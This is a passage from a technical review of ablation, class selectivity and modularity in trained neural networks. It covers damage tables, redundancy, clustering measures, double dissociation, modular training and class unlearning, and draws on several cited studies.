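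In the clothing network, a class's most selective units were not always its most active ones. More than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, so assigning every unit to the class it is most selective for would produce a much larger set for trousers. Removing that set would probably do more damage simply because it contains more units.

Similar classes didn't necessarily have similar patterns of activity, selectivity or damage in these networks. This seems to conflict with the vision transformer results, in which related superclasses tended to lose accuracy together. The maps are weaker evidence, since the group compared them by eye and based the activity colours on the response to one example image per class. The group also removed only one neuron or filter at a time, so it did not test whether neurons that are active together matter as a population.

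The group measured damage with a ratio similar to the selectivity index. They subtracted the average loss of the other classes from the largest class loss, then divided by the sum of the two. If removing a unit affects only one class, the ratio is 1 whether that class loses 0.1 points or 50. The specificity score avoids this problem because it uses a difference instead of a ratio.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested selectivity and activity together by removing larger groups. They used AlexNet with 50 ImageNet classes and 50 images of each. For every layer and target class, the procedure was:

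1. Compute each unit's mean activation on the target class and on a random selection of other classes.
2. Take the difference between the two means as the unit's selectivity and their average level as its activity.
3. Sort the layer's units into four equal strips by selectivity, then divide each strip into four equal cells by activity. Each of the 16 cells then holds a sixteenth of the layer.
4. Set all the units in one cell to zero and record how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking. A fall from first to fourth counts as a rank deficit of three.
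5. Separately, train a linear probe on the cell. This is a simple classifier that tries to identify the class from a weighted sum of those units' activations alone.

Removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage, far more than removing its neighbours. Removing selective units that were less active did much less damage. Hayne's group suggest that this could explain why earlier studies, which mixed the two kinds of unit, found a weak link between selectivity and class damage.

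The most important layer varied between classes. For bookcases it was the third convolutional layer, where removing the top cell lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of bird, it was the last hidden layer, and the drop never exceeded 60 places. Comparisons between layers are less reliable than comparisons within one, because cells in different layers contain different numbers of units.

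The group repeated the experiment with eight classes on three other convolutional networks: VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Removing the top cell did the most damage in all three. The contrast with other cells was clear in VGG16, but other cells also mattered in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The paper suggests that batch normalisation may spread class information over more units, and it lists VGG16 and MobileNetV2 as the networks that use batch normalisation. In their standard versions, however, ResNet101 uses it and VGG16 does not. With that corrected, the contrast is clearest in the two networks without batch normalisation, which fits the explanation better.

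Selectivity and activity are hard to separate in this design. A unit's mean on the target class equals its activity plus half its selectivity, so the top cell tends to contain the units that respond most strongly to the target. Strong response alone might explain the damage. Comparing the top cell with units that respond just as strongly to the target, but equally strongly to other classes, would test this. The analysis also reports the deficit only for the target class, so it can't distinguish units that matter specifically for bookcases from units that matter for every class.

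The linear probes were most accurate on groups of units that preferred the target class and on groups that strongly preferred other classes. But removing the units that preferred other classes did not affect the network's ability to identify the target class.

This is good evidence that a probe can find information in units whose removal does no harm, but weaker evidence that the network does not use those units. A dog unit helps a probe recognise cats because near-zero output from the unit rules out dogs. Since its output on a cat image is already near zero, setting it to zero changes almost nothing. If the network does use the unit to tell cats from dogs, the damage should appear on dog images, some of which the network might now label as cats. A full damage table would include those errors.

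### Two studies outside vision

In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) removed neurons that two classes share, though from an audio model. The model has the architecture of a vision transformer and was trained to predict hidden parts of sound recordings. They looked for neurons that fired often for a few classes and rarely for the rest. Of the model's 36,864 neurons, classical music and jazz shared 26 of this kind, and angry and happy speech shared 22.

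Setting the 22 emotion neurons to zero lowered accuracy on anger and happiness but only slightly changed accuracy on the other emotions. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. This pattern is expected if anger and happiness both depend on the shared neurons, perhaps because angry and happy speech both express high arousal.

The music result is harder to explain. The model classified all the classical and jazz recordings correctly before the removal. The only effect the paper describes is an improvement for country and pop, while random removal had no effect. The paper's suggested explanation is that the model had relied too heavily on the shared neurons and so misclassified other genres. That is possible, but the result doesn't show that classifying classical music and jazz depends on those neurons. Each genre has only 100 recordings in total, so a few changed classifications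 could account for a visible gain. The study also didn't match the random neurons to the shared ones for activity, or remove the neurons specific to each class for comparison.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built damage tables for six language models. In place of classes, they used 46 tasks grouped into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons by an attribution score, then tested how removing those neurons affected every other task. They left out each set's effect on its own task, because removing neurons chosen for their importance to a task should damage that task anyway.

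Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Overlap was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. The accuracy loss was about ten times as large within a domain as across domains, while the overlap was only about four times as large. The same experimental design would suit CIFAR-100, with classes in place of tasks and superclasses in place of domains.

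The group's main method replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a similar problem that has a different answer. On one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, they compared this with replacing the activation with its mean or with zero. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons removed | Value from another problem | Mean | Zero |
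|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within domains than between them, but the amount of damage depended on the method. Using values from another problem did two to eight times as much damage within a domain as the other methods, because it adds evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. The pattern of damage can therefore be compared across tables made with different methods, but the numbers can't.

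Set size has a similar effect, and it also matters whether the accuracy losses are compared as a ratio or a difference. Removing the top 0.05% of neurons from the same model reduced accuracy by 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 points between them. Removing the top 5% reduced it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The ratio fell from 12.9 to 2.6, which suggests that larger sets are less specific. But the difference, which the specificity score uses, rose from 13.8 to 26.4 points. Reporting only one of these measures at one set size could make the same network look more or less specialised.

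### When a small loss hides a real contribution

A damage table can also understate how much a class depends on its set. Suppose 100 units each add 0.1 to the cat output's lead over the dog output, and a constant term subtracts 6. On a typical cat image, the lead is 10 − 6 = 4. Removing any 30 of the units lowers the lead to 1, and the label stays the same. Removing 50 lowers it to −1, and the label changes to "dog". Removing 30 units therefore doesn't reduce accuracy on such images, even though all 30 contributed to the correct label.

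Measures that change gradually can reveal the removed units' contribution. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the output for the correct class, its margin over the highest competing output, and the share of images whose predicted label changes. In the example, the margin falls from 4 to 1 after the first removal, a substantial loss of evidence.

Trained image models contain a great deal of duplication. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked neurons at random from the last hidden layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, then trained a linear classifier on them to sort CIFAR-10 images. With only 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons, the classifier came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer. Different random choices gave very similar results, so the useful information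 was spread throughout the layer rather than confined to a special group.

Some tasks require more of the layer than others. The table shows the share of neurons that the group could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flower species | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
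| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

CIFAR-100 and the flower collection may need more neurons because they each have about 100 classes, compared with 10 in CIFAR-10 and 37 in the pet collection. The redundancy gradually disappeared when the group trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower final layers. Training with dropout hardly changed the redundancy, although dropout might be expected to spread information more widely.

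If many random fifths of a layer perform nearly as well as the whole layer, a class set containing 20% of the units has substitutes among the rest. Removing the set should then cause only a small loss, even if the network had been using it. A small loss therefore does not show that the removed units did nothing, or that the class's "real" units are elsewhere.

However, these results can't predict the size of the loss in an ablation experiment. Nanda's group trained a new classifier for each subset of neurons, so its weights could be fitted to whichever neurons remained. An ablated network keeps its old weights and may do much worse. The experiment shows that the information was available in the remaining neurons, but not that the network's own output layer would use it.

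Duplication doesn't protect every class equally. As Nanda's group discarded more neurons, the losses were concentrated in a few classes. Removing neurons at random can therefore produce an uneven row in a damage table, which a reader without the random baseline could mistake for evidence of class-specific units.

As with two duplicate units, the direct test is to remove the two sets separately and then together. In the example with 100 units, removing either of two separate groups of 30 doesn't change the label, but removing both does, because the lead falls to −2. This test also needs random pairs of sets of the same sizes, since accuracy can also collapse when too many units are missing in total.

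## When the evidence supports a claim of modularity

Researchers use "modularity" for at least three properties of a network: (1) its units form groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them, (2) its units form groups whose members respond alike or affect the output alike, or (3) some of its parts are needed for one function and not for others. A network can have one of these properties without the others, so evidence for one doesn't establish the rest.

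### Groups with strong internal connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, look for groups in the weights alone, without running any images. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are units, and the absolute weight between two units is the strength of their link. For two convolutional channels, they add up the absolute weights in the part of the filter that connects them. An algorithm then looks for a division into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with a low normalised cut:

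$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links from group $i$ to the rest of the network, and $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the total link strength of the units in the group. Each term of the n-cut is therefore the share of a group's link strength that goes to other groups. If units were assigned at random to 12 equal groups, that share would be about 11/12 for each group, and the n-cut would be about 11.

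A clustering algorithm finds some structure even in random weights, so the researchers also clustered copies of each network with the weights of every layer shuffled. Six ImageNet networks from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families reliably had lower cuts than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually did no better than their shuffled copies, except for some trained with dropout and then pruned.

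A network can score as more modular than every shuffled copy of itself and still be far from modular. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports on ten small fully connected networks trained on pictures of clothing. All ten scored as more modular than all 320 of their shuffled copies. But when the networks were divided into four groups, an average of 47% of a group's link strength went outside the group, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

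Groups of this kind can also form when classes are arbitrary. In another experiment from the 2020 paper, networks memorised 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for the clothing networks, and every network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. The images in each class had nothing in common, so the groups could not have been detecting features of a class.

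Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters of neurons form when a task has parts that a network can compute separately. They tested this with pictures of two digits side by side. Networks that had to add two unrelated digits were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks whose two digits always matched. Telling cats from dogs doesn't divide into parts this way, because the network has to recognise both from the same pixels.

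### Groups that respond alike or have similar effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, group units by what they do. They trained 249 small networks on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and scored the similarity of every pair of units in a layer. Upstream measures compare how two units respond to inputs, for example through the covariance of their activations. Downstream measures compare how changes in the two units affect the output or the loss. For each measure, the researchers searched for the grouping with the highest score

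$$Q=\sum_c\left(e_c-a_c^2\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the share of all similarity that lies within group $c$, and $a_c$ is the share assigned to the group's units when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two members. The term $a_c^2$ is the share expected within the group by chance. Two equal groups with no similarity between them score 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If half of the similarity lies between the groups, the score is 0.

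Upstream and downstream measures largely disagreed about which units belong together. Untrained networks showed the same disagreement, and training reduced it only slightly.

Upstream and downstream measures could group the units of an image classifier differently. One unit might detect a cat's face from the front and another from the side. They rarely fire on the same photograph, so an upstream measure separates them. Both raise the cat output, so a downstream measure groups them together. Conversely, a fur unit and a grass unit may both fire on most photographs of dogs but support different labels.

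Class sets chosen by activity are based on upstream information, while a damage table measures the downstream effects of ablation. Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream measures disagreed, which is another reason not to infer one from the other. They used small networks and a simple task, so the size of the disagreement in modern classifiers is unknown.

The choice of measure can also make a positive result more likely. When Hod and colleagues tested whether groups of units in a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 respond to common features, the groups based on correlated activity did especially well. The grouping method partly explains this, because units with correlated activity are likely to respond to the same features.

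A higher $Q$ doesn't always mean that a network divides its work more. Dropout raised $Q$ more than any other method Lange's group tried, although they had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but units within a group became near-copies of each other, which increased the contrast between groups. The researchers suggest that this duplication may also explain why dropout made the networks in Filan's study more clusterable.

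### Weights that one class needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) define a module by the function that depends on it, and look for modules among weights instead of units. They compare units to wires, which can carry signals for several functions. For example, a unit that detects fur might support "cat" through one weight and "dog" through another, so the two classes would share the unit but not those weights.

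Their method finds the weights that only one class needs:

1. Train a network and freeze its weights.
2. Learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The training rewards good performance on a chosen task and penalises keeping weights that the task doesn't need.
3. Learn one mask using images of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and another using images of only nine.
4. Treat the weights that the nine-class mask deletes, but the ten-class mask keeps, as exclusive to the missing class.

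The researchers used the ten-class mask for the output layer in both cases, so the method couldn't remove a class by disconnecting its output. The table shows some results for a small convolutional network, averaged over ten runs. The gain in the last column is for the class that most often replaced the correct answer. All changes are in percentage points.

| Class whose weights were removed | Accuracy before | Fall in accuracy | Labels that gained most | Accuracy gain of the main replacement |
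|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 85% | 63 | Bird (24), ship (19) | 4 |
| Automobile | 90% | 48 | Truck (36), ship (6) | 5 |
| Cat | 66% | 64 | Dog (36), frog (10) | 11 |
| Dog | 70% | 63 | Cat (43), bird (8) | 11 |
| Truck | 88% | 57 | Automobile (40), airplane (7) | 4 |

The damage was even greater in a 110-layer residual network, where accuracy on airplanes fell from 92% to 1%. In the small network, the accuracy losses were roughly 30–40% smaller without dropout.

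The network's wrong answers suggest which features survived. The researchers think it confused airplanes with birds and ships because all three often appear against a blue background. Trucks and automobiles have similar shapes and wheels, and both appear on roads. These results fit a network in which classes share many features but also depend on some weights of their own.

The method may overstate how separate the exclusive weights are. It chooses a mask that keeps the other nine classes accurate, so they should lose little accuracy. The training images include no cats, so every "cat" answer is an error, and the mask can improve its score by deleting evidence for cats. This could explain why accuracy on dogs rose by 11 points. A weight that normally helps with dogs can also count as exclusive to cats if the network has a duplicate, because "exclusive" here means only that the other classes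 can do without the weight.

### Overlap, specific damage and double dissociation

Low overlap between class sets is the weakest evidence for modularity. It describes which units met a scoring rule, but doesn't show that the network's output for a class depends on those units or that the other units have no effect on it.

Damage specific to one class is stronger evidence. If removing the cat set ruins accuracy on cats but not on trucks, the removed units matter more to cats. But cats may also be easier to disrupt. The small network in the table recognised only 66% of cats before ablation, compared with 88% of trucks, so a general disturbance might cause more new errors on cats than on trucks.

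A double dissociation addresses this problem. Removing set $a$ harms class $a$ but not class $b$, and removing set $b$ harms class $b$ but not class $a$. If cats were only more fragile than trucks, removing the truck set should harm cats at least as much as trucks. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries.

However, a double dissociation can occur in a network with no separate modules. Suppose a layer has ten units in a row, and each of six classes uses five neighbouring units. Class 1 uses u1 to u5, class 2 uses u2 to u6, and so on up to class 6, which uses u6 to u10. The network recognises a class if at least three of its five units remain.

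Classes 1 and 2 show a perfect double dissociation even though they share four units, which is most of the units in each class. Removing u1, u2 and u3 leaves class 1 with two units and class 2 with three, so only class 1 fails. Removing u2, u3 and u6 leaves class 1 with three units, class 2 with two and every other class with at least three, so only class 2 fails. Yet no boundary divides the layer into modules. A cut between u5 and u6, for example, would split the units of classes 2, 3, 4 and 5.

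Competition between outputs can also produce a double dissociation, without any change to the hidden units. Each output has a constant term, called a bias, that raises or lowers its score for every image. Lowering the cat bias makes the network miss cats and stops it from calling dogs cats. Lowering the dog bias makes it miss dogs and stops it from calling cats dogs.

The cat and dog results in the table are a double dissociation, since removing either class's weights ruined the network's accuracy on that class and improved it on the other. Csordás and colleagues did not change the output layer, but changing hidden weights can shift the balance between two outputs much as changing output weights can. The network labeled most of the misclassified cats as dogs and vice versa, so it probably still detected features common to both.

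### Sufficiency and repeated training

Researchers can also test sufficiency by keeping only the units or weights assigned to a function, removing everything else and checking whether the function survives. They should also test the other functions. In the ten-unit example, u1 to u5 are enough for class 1, but keeping them also leaves class 2 with four units and class 3 with three. The network would still recognise all three classes, which reveals the sharing that the double dissociation missed.

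Csordás's group found a clear case of modularity outside image classification. They trained a fully connected network to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, and learned a mask for each sum. The answers were remainders after division by 100, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

| Weights in use | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
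| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for pair 1 | 100% | 1% |
| Only those for pair 2 | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| All except those for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |

Each set of weights is enough to compute its own sum, and removing either one does little harm to the other sum. This is strong evidence for separate parts, but both parts do addition, so the network learned the same operation twice. The researchers conclude that weight sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks were. Two classes could therefore have separate weights even if the network computes much the same thing for both.

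Learning a mask can also create a working subnetwork instead of finding one. Researchers have found subnetworks that classify images well inside networks with random weights, as the 2020 paper on pruned networks notes. Those weights were never trained, so the ability must have come from the search for a mask. Learning masks of the same size on an untrained network would show how much of a result comes from the search. Sets chosen by a fixed rule, such as the most selective 10% of units, carry less of this risk.

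Finally, the pattern of damage, like the pattern of overlap, should recur in networks trained from different random starting weights. Over ten runs, the fall in accuracy on cats had a standard deviation of only 4 points. The confusions were also similar in the small network with and without dropout and in the residual network. Csordás's group infers that the confusions come mostly from the data. A pattern can therefore recur because airplanes and ships are both photographed against blue backgrounds.

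### Networks trained to be modular

A recent study measured separation in an ordinary classifier and then trained networks to have more of it. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the inputs and outputs of a layer into $k$ matching groups, or clusters. They then calculate the share of squared weight that stays inside them:

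$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

The score $C$ is 1 if no weight connects different clusters, and about $1/k$ if the $k$ clusters are chosen at random. In a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters that the researchers found scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters, so about 40% of the squared weight still connected different clusters. Scores were lower with more clusters.

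The true gap from chance could be smaller, because a clustering algorithm also finds divisions of random weights that score above $1/k$. Shuffled copies like those in Filan's study would give a fairer baseline. But the algorithm doesn't check every division, so it may have missed a better one.

The researchers then fixed the clusters in advance, grouping neighbouring units arbitrarily, and rewarded the network for a high $C$ during training:

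$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\lambda C$$

With four clusters, different clusters specialised in different CIFAR-10 classes. The group tested this by running the network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. One cluster was enough to recognise deer, and the network failed to do so without it. The same was true of another cluster for trucks. The cluster that mainly recognised ships also helped with airplanes and birds, so some sharing remained between classes.

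The group also pruned each network down to the connections needed for one class at a time. On average, the ordinary network needed 61% more of its parameters than the modular one.

These results show that a network can learn CIFAR-10 with its weights divided into nearly separate clusters. They don't show that ordinary networks contain such clusters, and the score of 0.6 suggests that they don't. Similarly, training against selectivity can show that a network could work without it, but not whether an existing network uses it.

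The separation may not extend through the whole network either. The penalty applies only to selected layers, and the clustered CIFAR-10 layer shown in the paper is fully connected. Classes with separate clusters in that layer could still share edge and texture detectors in the earlier convolutional layers.

A low $C$ also doesn't rule out functional specialisation in ordinary networks. Csordás's group found weights that mattered mainly to one class in networks trained without any penalty. Those weights could be scattered among the rest, with strong connections to units that every class uses. An ordinary classifier can therefore have class-specific parts that aren't isolated from each other.

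### Class unlearning as a practical test

Class unlearning means editing a trained classifier so that it behaves as if it had never seen a class. If each class had its own module, deleting that module should achieve this. The standard of comparison is a network retrained from scratch without the unwanted images, which *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) calls the oracle. Its definition requires only that the edited network's outputs match the oracle's, so the hidden layers may still differ.

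In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) applied seven existing unlearning methods to a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how far apart the classes were in each edited network's hidden activations and compared these distances with those in a retrained network. Several methods stopped the network from predicting the forgotten class but left more of that class's structure in the deep layers than retraining did.

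The output bias was part of the explanation. Suppose a cat photograph gives the cat output a score of 8 and the dog output a score of 5. Lowering the cat bias by 10 changes the cat score to −2, so the network classifies the photograph as a dog. The hidden activations don't change, and restoring the bias would restore the original classification. Several of the existing methods made the forgotten class's bias strongly negative. In a damage table, such an edit can show no accuracy left on cats and none lost on other classes, even though it removed nothing the network had learned about cats.

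The researchers' own method, DAMP, edits the hidden layers. It takes the forgotten class's mean activation in a layer and subtracts the part that a combination of the other classes' means can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is a direction $q$ specific to the class. The method then makes the next layer's weights $W$ less sensitive to that direction:

$$W'=W\left(I-\alpha\,qq^{\top}\right)$$

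$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit from 0 to 1, with larger values in deeper layers.

In the earlier two-unit example, class A produces activations of (3, 1) and class B produces (1, 3). To forget A, the method splits A's activations into a multiple of B's, 0.6 × (1, 3) = (0.6, 1.8), and a remainder specific to A, (2.4, −0.8). At full strength, it removes the remainder, so the next layer responds to A as if it were a faint example of B, while its response to B doesn't change. Unlearning succeeds here even though both classes use both units, so its success is not evidence that a class had its own units.

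According to the paper, DAMP came closer to the results of retraining than some earlier methods did, on four image datasets and in both convolutional networks and transformers. The comparison of hidden layers is more informative than the comparison of biases, which favours DAMP because the method never changes biases.

Ablation can reduce a network's accuracy on a class even if its hidden layers still contain the information needed to identify that class. A direct check is to keep the ablated network's hidden layers fixed, train a new output layer on images of every class, and measure accuracy on the affected class again. If accuracy recovers, the ablation stopped the network from using the information but did not erase it.

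Recovery from the ablated network still needs to be compared with recovery from a network that never saw the class. A network trained on dogs, deer and horses has features for fur, ears and legs, so a new output layer could probably learn to recognise cats from them. If cats are equally easy to recover from the ablated network and from one retrained without cats, the remaining information may come from features that other animals need. If cats are much easier to recover from the ablated network, the ablation left some of what the original network learned from cats.
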